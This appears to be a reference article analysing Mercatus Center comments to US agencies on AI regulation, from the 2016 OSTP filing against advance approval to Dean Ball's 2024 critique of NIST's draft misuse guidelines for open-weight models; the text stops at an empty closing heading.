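# Mercatus Center public interest comments to US agencies on AI regulation

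## What the comments are, who writes them and how agencies use them

The Mercatus Center is a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, with offices in Arlington, Virginia. Its scholars, many of them economists and lawyers, study the effects of regulation and publish research papers, policy briefs and opinion columns. When a US federal agency asks for the public's views, a Mercatus scholar may submit a signed response, which the centre calls a "public interest comment". Since 2016 a handful of these comments have dealt with artificial intelligence. They cover whether developers should need official permission before releasing a system, who should set technical standards, how government should treat models that anyone can download, and how agencies should use AI in their own work.

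Private donors fund the centre. Foundations connected with the industrialist Charles Koch have been among the largest, and Koch has sat on its board. Some of its scholars also teach at the university. Stratmann (2025), for example, signed *Request for Information* as both a professor of economics there and a senior research fellow at Mercatus.

Mercatus Center was filing public interest comments long before it addressed AI, and AI comments remain a small share of the total. Its *Technology and Innovation* page lists comments on sports blackout rules, children's online privacy, drone test sites and the National Broadband Plan, and its *Regulation page* lists one on charter flights. The centre uses the label "public interest comment" loosely, applying it also to letters to congressional committees, which no agency had requested.

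### The form of a comment

The first page of each comment lists, below the title, the author's name and position, the agency, the name of the proceeding, the opening and closing dates of the comment period, the submission date, and a number that links the comment to the agency's request. This is usually the docket number, which identifies the public file where the agency collects everything it receives on one matter. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer and Castillo 2016) instead gives a document number, which identifies the agency's notice rather than the file. Anyone searching for the comments in government records has to allow for both kinds of number.

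Each first page also carries a disclaimer that the ideas in the document are not official positions of the centre or the university. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, wrote more strongly that Mercatus "does not take institutional positions on matters of public policy". An argument in a comment therefore belongs to the person who signed it, and other Mercatus authors may disagree with it.

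The disclaimer establishes who is responsible for a given argument, but it doesn't affect which scholars the centre hires or what they tend to think, so it is no reason to expect a wide range of opinion. On its technology page, the Mercatus Center describes its research as making the case for a "permissionless" approach, in which people may try new technologies by default and government deals with problems if they appear. Thierer and Castillo likewise described the centre's book, law review articles and earlier agency filings as explaining one "policy vision".

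### The filings on AI

Seven AI comments have a known author and date. Three of them answered a request for information (RFI), an agency's open call for views that proposes no binding rule. Two of these, from 2016 and 2025, went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The third, *Federal Agencies Should Stay in the Back Seat for AI Standard Setting* (Chan, Jensen and Zhong, 2019), went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.

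Another three comments responded to draft guidance. Ball's was about a NIST draft. The other two went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which also oversees how agencies regulate. Thierer's *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance* (2020) discussed how agencies should regulate private uses of AI, and Mittelsteadt's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?* (2023) discussed how agencies should use AI themselves.

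Only one of the seven comments addressed a proposed binding rule. In *The Relevant Statutes Do Not Authorize the Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, Vollmer (2023) challenged the legal basis of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) plan to regulate conflicts of interest when financial firms use predictive software on their customers.

Two more comments are known only by their titles, which appeared in the AI listing on the Mercatus Center's website in April 2024. The listing seems to be in reverse date order and places them between Thierer's comment of March 2020 and Mittelsteadt's of December 2023, so they probably date from that period.

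| Filed | Agency | Docket or document number | Author | Post when filing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2016 | OSTP | 2016-15082 | Thierer and Castillo | Senior research fellow; program manager | Case against advance approval of AI |
| 31 May 2019 | NIST | 190312229-9229-01 | Chan and colleagues | Zhong: senior research fellow, Mercatus. Chan: senior economist, Bates White. Jensen: director of a centre at the American Enterprise Institute | Government's role in technical standards |
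| 13 March 2020 | OMB | 2020-00261 | Thierer | Senior research fellow | Draft guidance on regulating AI |
| 29 September 2023 | SEC | S7-12-23 | Vollmer | Senior affiliated scholar | Legal authority for a rule on predictive software |
| 5 December 2023 | OMB | OMB-2023-0020 (the comment itself gives 2023-24269) | Mittelsteadt | Research fellow | Agencies' own use of AI |
| 9 September 2024 | NIST | NIST-2024-0002 | Ball | Research fellow | Open-weight models in draft misuse guidelines |
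| 27 October 2025 | OSTP | OSTP-TECH-2025-0067 | Stratmann | Professor of economics; senior research fellow | AI rules for tribal governments |
| Probably 2020–2023 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | "Sectoral approach" to AI accountability |
| Probably 2020–2023 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | "Sectoral approach" to AI and cloud competition |

The table may well be incomplete. The April 2024 listing showed four AI comments but left out three that already existed, namely Vollmer's and the ones from 2016 and 2019. Mercatus also spreads its comments over several subject pages. Vollmer's appears under regulation and Ball's under technology, so a comment to a banking regulator or the Copyright Office could easily be listed under another heading.

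The 2019 filing may not belong in this set. Only one of its three authors, Weifeng Zhong, worked at Mercatus. It lacks the centre's usual first page, and the authors called the views "solely ours". Authors also change employers, so a comment can be wrongly attributed to Mercatus because its author once worked there. Adam Thierer, who signed two of the comments above, later moved to the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. In 2023 he answered the Commerce Department's questions about AI accountability on behalf of R Street, as the opening lines of his *Comments of the R Street Institute* make clear.

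### From an agency's request to its decision

The process starts with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) there. NTIA asked what measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. It set a June deadline and promised to rely on the answers in writing a report.

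Authors then upload their comments, often on the closing day, as they did for five of the seven dated Mercatus filings. The agency logs each comment and puts it in the public file. The government's copy of Williams (2025), *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, a submission by another advocacy group, shows the date of receipt, a tracking number and the number of the request it answers. The public record is complete up to this stage, so anyone can check that a comment arrived.

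What happens next depends on the kind of proceeding. If the agency is making a binding rule, it normally has to follow the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes the proposed rule, takes written comments and then issues a final rule with an explanation. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to significant comments. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that would call for a change in the rule if it were correct. An agency that ignores such a comment risks having a court strike down the rule, so its staff answer objections in writing, often at great length.

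Vollmer's objection was of that kind, because the rule could not stand if Congress had never given the SEC the power it was claiming. The SEC would have had to address the objection to adopt the rule, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration. So even the one binding proceeding on the list ended before the agency had to respond.

An RFI creates no such duty. The agency may adopt a suggestion, ignore it or never publish anything. NTIA had no rule in prospect. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, pointed out in its comment that NTIA "is not a regulatory agency" and has limited authority to intervene. Draft guidance falls in between. The public can see a text and propose changes, but the 1946 act exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment, and so from the duty to reply.

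The volume of comments also makes it harder to trace an idea to its source. NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). When hundreds of people write about the same few questions, many will make the same suggestion. Agencies also don't have to say where they found an idea. Williams, Savickas and colleagues printed a notice on the cover of their 2025 submission allowing the government to reuse the contents in its AI Action Plan "without attribution".

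In his 2020 comment, Thierer favoured "soft law", meaning guidance, workshops and voluntary standards, because it can keep up with fast-moving technology. But he conceded that its informality leaves it open to abuse and makes it hard for the public to follow. He gave the example of driverless car security, on which four federal agencies had issued guidance or best practices that were not collected in one place. Soft law also leaves the least record of who persuaded whom, which makes it hard to trace a comment's influence on an agency.

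### Four kinds of evidence that a comment mattered

"Uptake" here means a traceable effect of a comment on what an agency wrote or did. Evidence for it falls into four grades that differ considerably in what they can prove.

Agencies use a comment most directly by citing it in their final document. A citation proves that somebody read the comment, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since agencies also cite comments to reject them or to support a decision they had already made.

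A change between an agency's draft and its final text can be stronger evidence of a comment's influence, especially if the comment asked for something unusual. The comments of 2016, 2019 and 2025 can't be tested this way because they answered open questions, so there was no draft to compare. Most of Thierer's 2020 comment praised OMB's draft, and praise for text that stays the same is not evidence of influence. But he also made one specific request, following his Mercatus colleague James Broughel, for a central, government-wide database of agency guidance modelled on Virginia's. If OMB had added such a database, his comment would have been a plausible source, though Broughel had already argued for one in the press.

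Mittelsteadt's comment is a better test because he asked for more. He wanted OMB to require AI training for staff at all levels and to weigh the drawbacks of not using AI, such as when an office relies on a few human translators and most foreign-language speakers get no real-time help. He proposed "regulatory burden notification channels" so that the junior staff who write code and contracts could tell senior officials which procedures were hindering their work. He also asked for measures of how deeply each agency was using its AI systems, because an inventory alone doesn't show which tools are working and which have been abandoned. On the draft's eight minimum practices for higher-risk systems, he was unsure how heavy the burden would be and urged OMB to keep it light.

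OMB issued its final guidance in 2024, and Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Lost in (Machine) Translation*, called it "top-down, rules-bound". He counted 15 new process requirements and standards that most agencies with AI systems would have to meet, and concluded that OMB had done the opposite of what he mainly asked for. This is one person's reading of a long document, and it leaves open whether OMB adopted any of his smaller proposals. Still, an author has every reason to claim success where he can, so his complaint is fairly good evidence that OMB did not follow his central request.

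Plain agreement, where the agency arrives at a view that the author shares with many others, is weaker than either. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability*, a chapter of the report from its 2023 inquiry, lists sector-specific accountability among the areas of significant agreement between commenters. One of the two Mercatus titles without a known author urges a "sectoral approach to AI accountability". We can learn very little from this match, because NTIA itself reported that the idea was common. The agency also coupled it with a call for capacity that cuts across sectors, which an advocate of a purely sectoral approach might not welcome.

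The last sign of influence is that an author takes public office, as Dean Ball did when he joined the White House in 2025. An official can shape policy far more directly than a commenter can, but that influence is the person's, and the comment may have had nothing to do with it. A government that hires someone whose views it already likes would probably have acted on those views anyway.

Mercatus's reputation for influence owes much to an episode unrelated to AI. In 2001 OMB asked the public to nominate existing regulations for reform, and Mercatus scholars nominated many. These nominations were unusually easy to trace because each named a particular rule, so an outsider could check whether OMB took it up and what the responsible agency then did. Even a match doesn't prove influence, because a new administration that invites complaints about regulation may already have its own list of rules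 to change. Outsiders had nothing so specific to check after OSTP's first request on AI, in 2016, because there were hardly any AI rules to nominate and Thierer and Castillo answered with a general principle.

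## The 2016 comment to the White House against advance approval

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June 2016 and listed eleven topics. Only the first, "the legal and governance implications of AI", was directly about law. The others included safety and control, research gaps, university teaching, training data and incentive prizes. The office wanted help choosing research directions and identifying problems, and said it might use the answers in a public report. Respondents had until 22 July and could write no more than 2,000 words.

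OSTP had not proposed any regulation, so Thierer and Castillo responded to academics who had. They wrote almost entirely about governance and argued against advance approval, meaning any rule, such as licensing or compulsory certification, that requires official permission before an AI system is released.

### The case for allowing AI by default

The comment started from "permissionless innovation", its name for the centre's usual approach of allowing new technologies by default. Under this approach, anyone who wants to stop a new technology has to make "a compelling case" that it will do serious harm. The comment contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which restricts an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. The two principles differ mainly in who must produce the evidence, and therefore in whether a technology is allowed when there is none.

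The precautionary principle, put this way, looks impossible to satisfy, since nobody can prove the absence of all harm. Few regulators require such proof. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, approves drugs with known side effects if the benefits outweigh them. Thierer and Castillo were therefore arguing against a stricter rule than most supporters of advance approval would want, although their complaints about delay and bad guesses would also apply to a milder rule.

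Their main evidence was the internet. They argued that the United States made permissionless innovation the basis of its internet policy in the early 1990s, that this became the "secret sauce" of the digital revolution, and that AI should get the same "light-touch" treatment. They supported this history with Thierer's own earlier writing and did not compare the United States with countries that had chosen differently, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to policy. The analogy is also weaker where software controls something physical, because a faulty driverless car can injure someone before anybody notices the fault.

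They also doubted that regulators can predict which uses of AI will be dangerous. They argued that officials who try to prevent hypothetical problems risk making "bad bets", and that their rules block experiments that might have produced better solutions. In a footnote they quoted the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that rules deal with the general case and so forbid some actions that would be beneficial or even make people safer. Wildavsky thought regulators often guess wrong about what is dangerous and compensate with blanket prohibitions.

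This is probably the best argument in the comment, because nobody counts the products that never appeared, and so their loss is easy to overlook. But waiting to regulate also has drawbacks, which depend on whether people can notice a harm and undo it. If a spam filter blocks the wrong messages, its maker can fix it the same day, but an injury is harder to undo. Thierer and Castillo did not discuss how to tell such cases apart beforehand, and their exception for "serious harm" requires the kind of forecast that they thought regulators make badly.

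In their view, AI made the forecasting problem worse because its boundaries are "amorphous and ever changing". Voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis all counted as AI in 2016, and a rule written for one could easily hamper another. This is a good reason not to pass a single approval law for everything called AI. It is a weaker argument against rules defined by use, since a medical regulator can require evidence for a diagnostic tool without deciding whether the tool is AI.

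Thierer and Castillo did not rule out government action. They wanted officials to try less restrictive remedies first, but did not list any. The closest they came to describing a procedure was a footnote quoting Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. She recommended that officials learn about a technology, identify its benefits and likely harms, and check whether existing law could deal with those harms before assuming that they need new rules.

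The comment asked for exemptions for systems that pose little or no risk, and conceded that others "may warrant more regulatory consideration" if they create substantial risks to public welfare. It gave no example or threshold, so it left open which systems, if any, are risky enough to need advance approval, the question that most divides the two sides.

### The economic estimate

The comment contains one economic estimate, that AI would have an impact of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years. The estimate comes from *Global Economic Impacts Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), a study by the consultancy Analysis Group that Facebook funded. Thierer and Castillo's footnote named Analysis Group but not Facebook. A year later, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) described it as a study for Facebook in *Artificial Intelligence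 and Public Policy*, a Mercatus research paper rather than an agency filing.

Chen and colleagues first estimated AI's economic effect from the amount invested in it. They multiplied private investment in AI of $14.9 billion a year by $1.99, an earlier estimate of the extra output from each dollar of business research. For venture capital of $1.9 billion a year, they used $3.33 per dollar. Together these came to about $360 billion over ten years, or $773 billion if investment kept growing. They thought this was too low because the totals left out other ways AI could add to growth, so they also asked how much AI would add if it affected growth in the same way as each of several past technologies.

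| Past technology | Implied impact of AI over ten years | What Chen and colleagues did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in information technology | $4.78 trillion | Rejected as too optimistic |
| Broadband internet | $1.49–5.89 trillion | Kept the low end |
| Mobile phones | $2.95–4.24 trillion | Kept the low end |
| Industrial robots | $2.23 trillion | Kept |

The $1.49 trillion comes from a finding that broadband had added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which Chen and colleagues applied to the projected output of high-income countries. For the $2.95 trillion, they applied the mobile phone result to the whole world, so the two ends of the range cover different sets of countries. They chose the range partly because it fell between results they had already judged too low and too high. They wrote that a single accurate estimate was "difficult (if not impossible)".

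Thierer and Castillo reported the range correctly. They added that the benefits could be greater under less strict assumptions, but did not mention the much lower figure based on investment. The bigger problem for their argument is that Chen and colleagues never compared lighter regulation with heavier regulation. A large estimate is a reason to get AI policy right, but it does not show how much of that value an approval rule would prevent, so a supporter of advance approval could accept it.

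### The proposals they opposed

Thierer and Castillo described several regulatory plans together as reflecting precautionary thinking. The plans would "establish a certification process requiring innovators to subject their technologies to regulatory review", or at least set up agencies to advise other officials. But three of them, by Andrew Tutt, Ryan Calo and Matthew Scherer, were quite different from one another.

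Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2016 working paper, fits the description best. He proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Developers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, much as drug companies do. Tutt doubted that courts could cope by themselves, because the behaviour of such algorithms is hard to predict and explain, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who was to blame. For much software, he wanted only lighter measures, such as standards and disclosure.

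Calo, a law professor, argued in a 2014 report for the Brookings Institution that knowledge of robotics was too thinly spread across government. His Federal Robotics Commission would have advised other agencies, legislators and courts, but would not, at least at first, have written rules for robots. The phrase about advising officials covers this plan, but the charge of precautionary thinking does not really fit, because nobody would have needed the commission's permission for anything.

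The comment is least accurate about Scherer. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer writes that AI systems can act in ways their designers did not foresee, which makes it hard to establish what caused a harm and who had control. He wanted to reduce the risk to the public and ensure that injured people were compensated. But he called his solution "an indirect form of AI regulation based on differential tort liability" (tort law is the law under which people sue for injuries).

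Under his Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe but would have no power to ban uncertified ones, so developers could still sell them. The makers and sellers of a certified system would face limited liability. Those who sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for the harm it caused even if nobody had been careless. A victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

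Yet Thierer and Castillo were quoting Scherer's article when they wrote of a process "requiring" regulatory review. His plan doesn't fit their definition of the precautionary principle either, because it would have allowed products to be sold before anyone had proved them safe.

If strict liability were expensive enough, a small company might not dare to sell an uncertified system, and would have no real choice about certification. Thierer and Castillo did not make this point in 2016. They did not discuss audits, and they never worked out a view of liability, which is odd because their policy was to deal with problems later and lawsuits are an obvious way to do so. In the 2017 research paper, Thierer and colleagues added a footnote saying that "an overly strict liability regime can likewise dull innovation". They attached it to a warning about making developers seek constant permission from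 regulators, so they evidently saw heavy liability and advance approval as similar threats. That would be an objection to the cost of Scherer's plan, but it wouldn't make certification compulsory.

Ball (2025), a later Mercatus scholar, proposed a bargain rather like Scherer's in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers of the most advanced systems could opt in to certification and in return receive protection from tort liability when customers misused their models. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would do the certifying, whereas Scherer wanted a public agency to do it. Ball's proposal was also a research paper, not a public interest comment.

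### What the White House published in October 2016

The White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, has the same title as the Mercatus comment, so the two are easy to confuse. The report came out in October 2016 and was the work of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies.

The council partly agreed with Thierer and Castillo on regulation. Where existing rules already covered a risk, it wanted officials to first consider whether those rules were adequate or needed adapting. If a regulatory response threatened to raise costs or delay useful products, officials should look for ways to reduce the burden without compromising safety or fair competition. None of the council's 23 recommendations called for an AI regulator or a general approval scheme. The council also found AI hard to define, but did not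 treat this as an objection to regulation.

But the council was comfortable with advance permission in particular industries, and drones were one of its main examples. Under an aviation rule that took effect in August 2016, commercial drone flights needed a licensed operator and had to stay in daylight, within sight, no higher than 400 feet and away from people. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely. This reverses the permissionless default by starting with restrictions.

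The council also wrote that if developers cannot reach "justified confidence" that a system is safe and controllable, the system "cannot and should not be deployed". It was discussing engineering practice, not proposing a law, but it still put the burden of proof on developers, which Thierer and Castillo opposed. It also partly addressed Calo's concern about expertise by recommending that agencies involve senior technical experts when they set policy for AI products.

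OSTP received 161 responses to its request. According to the council, the "general consensus" among them was against broad regulation of AI, at least for the time being. But Thierer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that many of the responses had called for precautionary intervention, mostly because of discrimination and inequality, and less because of job losses. They cited the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor among those who had raised the possibility of oversight or other government remedies for biased algorithms.

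Both accounts could be right, since someone can oppose broad regulation of AI and still want action against biased algorithms, but neither included a count. Felten and Lyons (2016), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) officials who announced the release of the responses, said that they came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry. The total of 161 is a poor guide to how many people gave a considered view. In the published file, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person accounts for three of the first seven entries and another sent the same text twice. One entry reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!" and another asks for legislation to put AI technology in the public domain.

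The council never mentioned Mercatus, Thierer or Castillo. The only responses it cited by name came from the AI company DeepMind and from Human Rights Watch, in a footnote on autonomous weapons. It also didn't use the comment's most recognisable parts, the phrase "permissionless innovation" and the estimate of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion. For the effect of automation on growth, it drew directly on a 2015 study of industrial robots, one of the studies Chen and colleagues had used.

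The uptake is therefore plain agreement, the weakest of the four grades, and it covers only part of the argument. Thierer and Castillo opposed broad regulation, but so did most other commenters, according to the council. It could easily have reached the same position without their comment.

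## Comments to the Commerce Department on standards, audits and open-weight models

Three years after the White House request, NIST asked a narrower question about what role federal agencies should play in developing technical standards for AI. A technical standard is an agreed definition, test or method, such as a common way to measure how fast a system runs. An executive order of February 2019 had required NIST to draw up a plan for federal engagement in developing these standards. Chan, Jensen and Zhong advised restraint.

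### The 2019 comment on technical standards

Chan and colleagues were practitioners as well as researchers. Chan and Zhong maintained an open-source machine learning project that uses state-controlled media to predict policy changes, and Jensen had co-created a library of open-source models for policy analysis. All three signed in a personal capacity.

They took two conditions for government involvement from the economics of standardisation: the market must fail to produce the right standards in the right amount, and government must have the knowledge and ability to correct the failure. They called these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

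They saw no sign of a market failure. SC 42, an international committee on AI standards, had published three standards and was developing 11 more. Five of its 15 officers were American, and no other country had more than two. Where such committees had not yet produced standards, companies and academics had made their own, such as MLPerf for measuring the performance of machine learning systems and SpaceNet for analysing satellite images.

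This shows that people were writing standards and that Americans had considerable influence over them, but not that there were enough standards or that they covered what buyers and the public most needed to know. Chan and colleagues covered only technical standards, as NIST had asked, and left out ethical and legal questions, where companies may have less reason to agree on a demanding test.

For the second condition, Chan and colleagues relied on the economist Paul David, who in 1987 described a "Blind Giant's Quandary" in which government has the most power over a technology's path early on, when it knows least about where the technology should go. They thought AI was at that stage because nobody could be sure which branch of machine learning would dominate research, or whether graphics processors would remain the leading hardware.

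David's point can also support acting early. A government that waits until it understands a technology will have lost much of its influence, and by then companies may be stuck with a poor standard because none of them can switch alone. Chan and colleagues listed this lock-in among the market failures officials should look for. Many standards also don't require choosing among competing technologies. For example, a test of how often a system makes mistakes works whatever chip the system runs on.

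They ended with questions for agencies to answer before acting. Is there a market failure? Does the government know of a better outcome, and if so, what stops market participants from learning of it too? How would government-led standards fix the problem, and at what cost to everyone else? Like Thierer and Castillo in 2016, they put the burden of proof on supporters of government action, but their test is easier to use because they described the evidence that would satisfy it.

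NIST published its plan in August 2019. The plan kept the American tradition that Chan and colleagues were defending, in which private bodies lead and companies adopt standards voluntarily. But it called for deeper and longer-term federal engagement, with closer coordination between agencies, more research on how to measure trustworthiness, and partnerships with industry and other countries. NIST rejected the advice to play only a minor role, but it planned to take part in private standards work, not to impose the government mandates that worried Chan and colleagues most. The executive order had already required some federal engagement. In 2023 NTIA was still citing NIST's commitment to standards work on accuracy, privacy, safety and bias.

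### NTIA's inquiry into audits, licensing and liability

NTIA asked 34 questions in its April 2023 request, with audits coming up throughout. It asked what audits should cover, how often they should happen, what they cost and who should pay. It asked whether audits could have much effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, and whether some accountability measures might hold back American developers. It also asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should come with quality assurance certificates.

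The request mentioned liability only to ask whether liability waivers would make credible audits easier to carry out. None of the questions used the word "licensing", although NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), an overview of the inquiry, lists "audits or licensing" among the regulatory requirements the agency had asked about.

No Mercatus filing in this inquiry has been found, but there may well be one. The untraced Mercatus comment calling for a "sectoral approach to AI accountability" dates from about the right period, uses NTIA's term for the subject, and seems to answer its question about whether policy should be "sectoral or horizontal". NTIA published an index of commenters by name, which would show whether Mercatus filed. By NTIA's count, about 175 of the comments came from organisations or people writing for them. About 15% of those, or roughly 26, came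 from academic and other research organisations, the group that would include any Mercatus comment.

Two other filings are easy to mistake for Mercatus's. Thierer filed his for R Street. Chilson and Rinehart (2023), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, used the same "public interest comment" label as Mercatus, but they worked at the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah. They argued that society already has ways to hold AI companies to account and that NTIA should look for sustained market failures before proposing more, much as Chan and colleagues had argued about standards. The center listed seven co-signers, none from Mercatus.

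NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024 with Goodman (2024) as principal author, described accountability as a chain. Developers disclose information, evaluators use it to test the developers' claims, and regulators, courts or customers impose consequences. A break anywhere weakens the rest, since disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it.

Goodman thought it impractical to require certification before release for all AI systems, because AI will end up in so many products. Some commenters, including OpenAI, strongly supported licences for the most capable models. OpenAI suggested that developers might need a licence to create models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe. Others, such as the startup advocacy group Engine, replied that licensing would protect large companies from competition. Goodman concluded that the benefits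 of requiring proof before release "have to be balanced" against easy entry into the market.

NTIA recommended that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. Some systems should be evaluated both before release, as some industries already require, and afterwards. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) quoted NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, who gave as examples systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health.

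Goodman favoured outside auditors because a company evaluating itself may be too lenient and often keeps the results private. She acknowledged that a company knows its own system best and that internal evaluation was more developed than external evaluation at the time. She also cited a commenter who doubted that the market would ensure rigorous audits, because any market pressure would probably favour lax ones. She thought an audit should at least check whether a system does what its developer claims, whether the developer has reduced the risks enough, where the data came from and whether the company has adequate internal controls.

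Goodman thought that developers and deployers of AI systems should have to prove that the systems "perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner". Thierer and Castillo had wanted the opposite default in 2016. But Goodman would require less than the proof of no harm that they had associated with the precautionary principle, because the audits would check whether a developer had reduced the risks enough rather than eliminated them.

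Goodman acknowledged the main objections, that audits cost too much for small companies and that there were few standards to audit against. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another group of commenters called the cost modest compared with total development spending. Both may be right, because a large laboratory could easily afford a sum that would bankrupt a startup. Limiting compulsory audits to high-risk systems only partly solves this problem, since small companies can also make high-risk products such as medical devices.

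The shortage of standards is the harder problem. Davidson compared AI audits with the financial audits of public companies, but AI auditors lacked the kind of widely accepted principles that accountants have. NTIA therefore also recommended that agencies help develop guidelines for audits and auditors, which would involve the government more in standards than Chan and colleagues wanted.

They had told officials to look for market failures, including a shortage of standards. But a shortage doesn't prove that the market has failed. Researchers may not yet know how to measure fairness or safety well, in which case government would struggle to set standards too. The two arguments for restraint are still in tension, because if government leaves standards to the market and delays requiring audits until standards exist, companies that want to avoid audits have little reason to develop standards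 quickly.

NTIA's recommendation on liability was much weaker. It asked agencies to work with interested parties on recommendations for applying existing liability rules to AI and, if necessary, supplementing them. Goodman hoped this would help establish who is responsible for a harm when one company builds a model and others adapt or sell it. According to *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NTIA expected courts to clarify the rules case by case, legislators possibly to change them, and agencies to contribute evidence. NTIA did not propose strict liability, which Thierer and colleagues had warned in 2017 could dull innovation.

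The footnotes to Goodman's discussion of licensing and audits name dozens of commenters, none of them from Mercatus.

### Ball's comment on the draft misuse guidelines

Mercatus doesn't appear in NIST's list of responses to its December 2023 request for information under President Biden's executive order on AI. The centre's only known contribution to NIST's work under that order was Dean Ball's September 2024 comment on AI 800-1, a draft from NIST's new US AI Safety Institute.

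The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. It deals with deliberate misuse, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, or creating child sexual abuse images. The institute set seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before building a model to publishing how they manage the risk. It listed practices under each objective and said that some might not suit every case.

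Ball complained that the draft treated open-source AI as "an inconvenient afterthought". He used "open-source" for what others call open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. He thought the institute had assumed throughout that developers keep control of their models, and had made recommendations that developers of open models could not follow.

His main evidence came from the 14 example safeguards in an appendix. He judged nine fully incompatible with open models and said another seemed to suggest not using open models at all. The remaining four applied only to training before release, so any developer could adopt them.

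Ball didn't list the nine, so a reader has to use the appendix to check his classification. He did quote the safeguard he counted separately, but he overstated what it asked for. The institute asked developers to "consider when it is appropriate" to make weights widely available, and warned that they would have few ways to reverse the decision. A developer could consider the question and still publish the weights.

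Ball inferred from the count that the institute had neglected open models, but the imbalance may also partly reflect a real difference between the models. A developer that runs its own model can watch for abuse and cut off a user, which it cannot do for copies of published weights on other people's computers. A fairer list might therefore not be much longer for open developers. Ball could still reasonably ask for better advice on the options they do have, and he suggested emerging methods to make safeguards harder to remove through fine-tuning (further training on new data).

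These methods were still a research goal two years later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists better resistance to tampering as a key aim for open-weight models.

Ball also objected to the third objective, on managing the risk of model theft. He argued that it treated weights as a closely guarded secret, so every open release would fail it. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute had asked for protection against theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", so a developer whose safety plan did not depend on secrecy could skip it. One of the practices under the objective omitted this condition and told developers to maintain security good enough to prevent theft, which makes Ball's reading easier to understand.

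The institute had also given open models some attention. It advised developers who could not monitor a widely available model to consider other ways of spotting patterns of misuse, and those who could not withdraw a model to plan how any misuse would affect their later releases. These passages are short, and the first names no methods, so a developer of open models would have learned little from them.

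### Had open models caused a major incident?

Ball accepted that open models involve "hypothetical security tradeoffs", but he argued that powerful ones had been available for as long as the institute had existed. In that time, he said, no major security incident could be attributed to open-source AI as a "but for" cause, meaning one without which the incident would not have happened. Goodman dates the institute to February 2024, so Ball's claim covered only about seven months.

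The "but for" test is also very hard to meet. An attacker who uses an open model could often have used a closed one, a search engine or a skilled friend instead, so the open model wasn't strictly necessary, even if it made the attack easier or more likely. Much misuse would also go undetected. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, developers who can't see how people use their models can't tell when someone has bypassed the safeguards. A lack of known incidents is therefore weaker evidence for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can watch for abuse.

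Later evidence partly supports him. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) found that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) said it was still unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models.

The record is worse for less catastrophic harms. The Singapore document calls open-weight models "empirically common for some forms of misuse". In 2023, before Ball's comment, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely available image generators to make child sexual abuse material. Ball might not have called this a "security incident", but the institute's draft explicitly covered it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such abuse, which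 is that users can remove safeguards from open models much more easily than from closed ones.

Ball's claim therefore seems to have held for catastrophes, at least until early 2026, but it has little bearing on the everyday abuse that the draft also covered. He argued more convincingly that open models help safety research, because outside researchers can examine them directly. He noted that a testing tool NIST released on the same day as the draft worked only on open models.

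### The January 2025 revision

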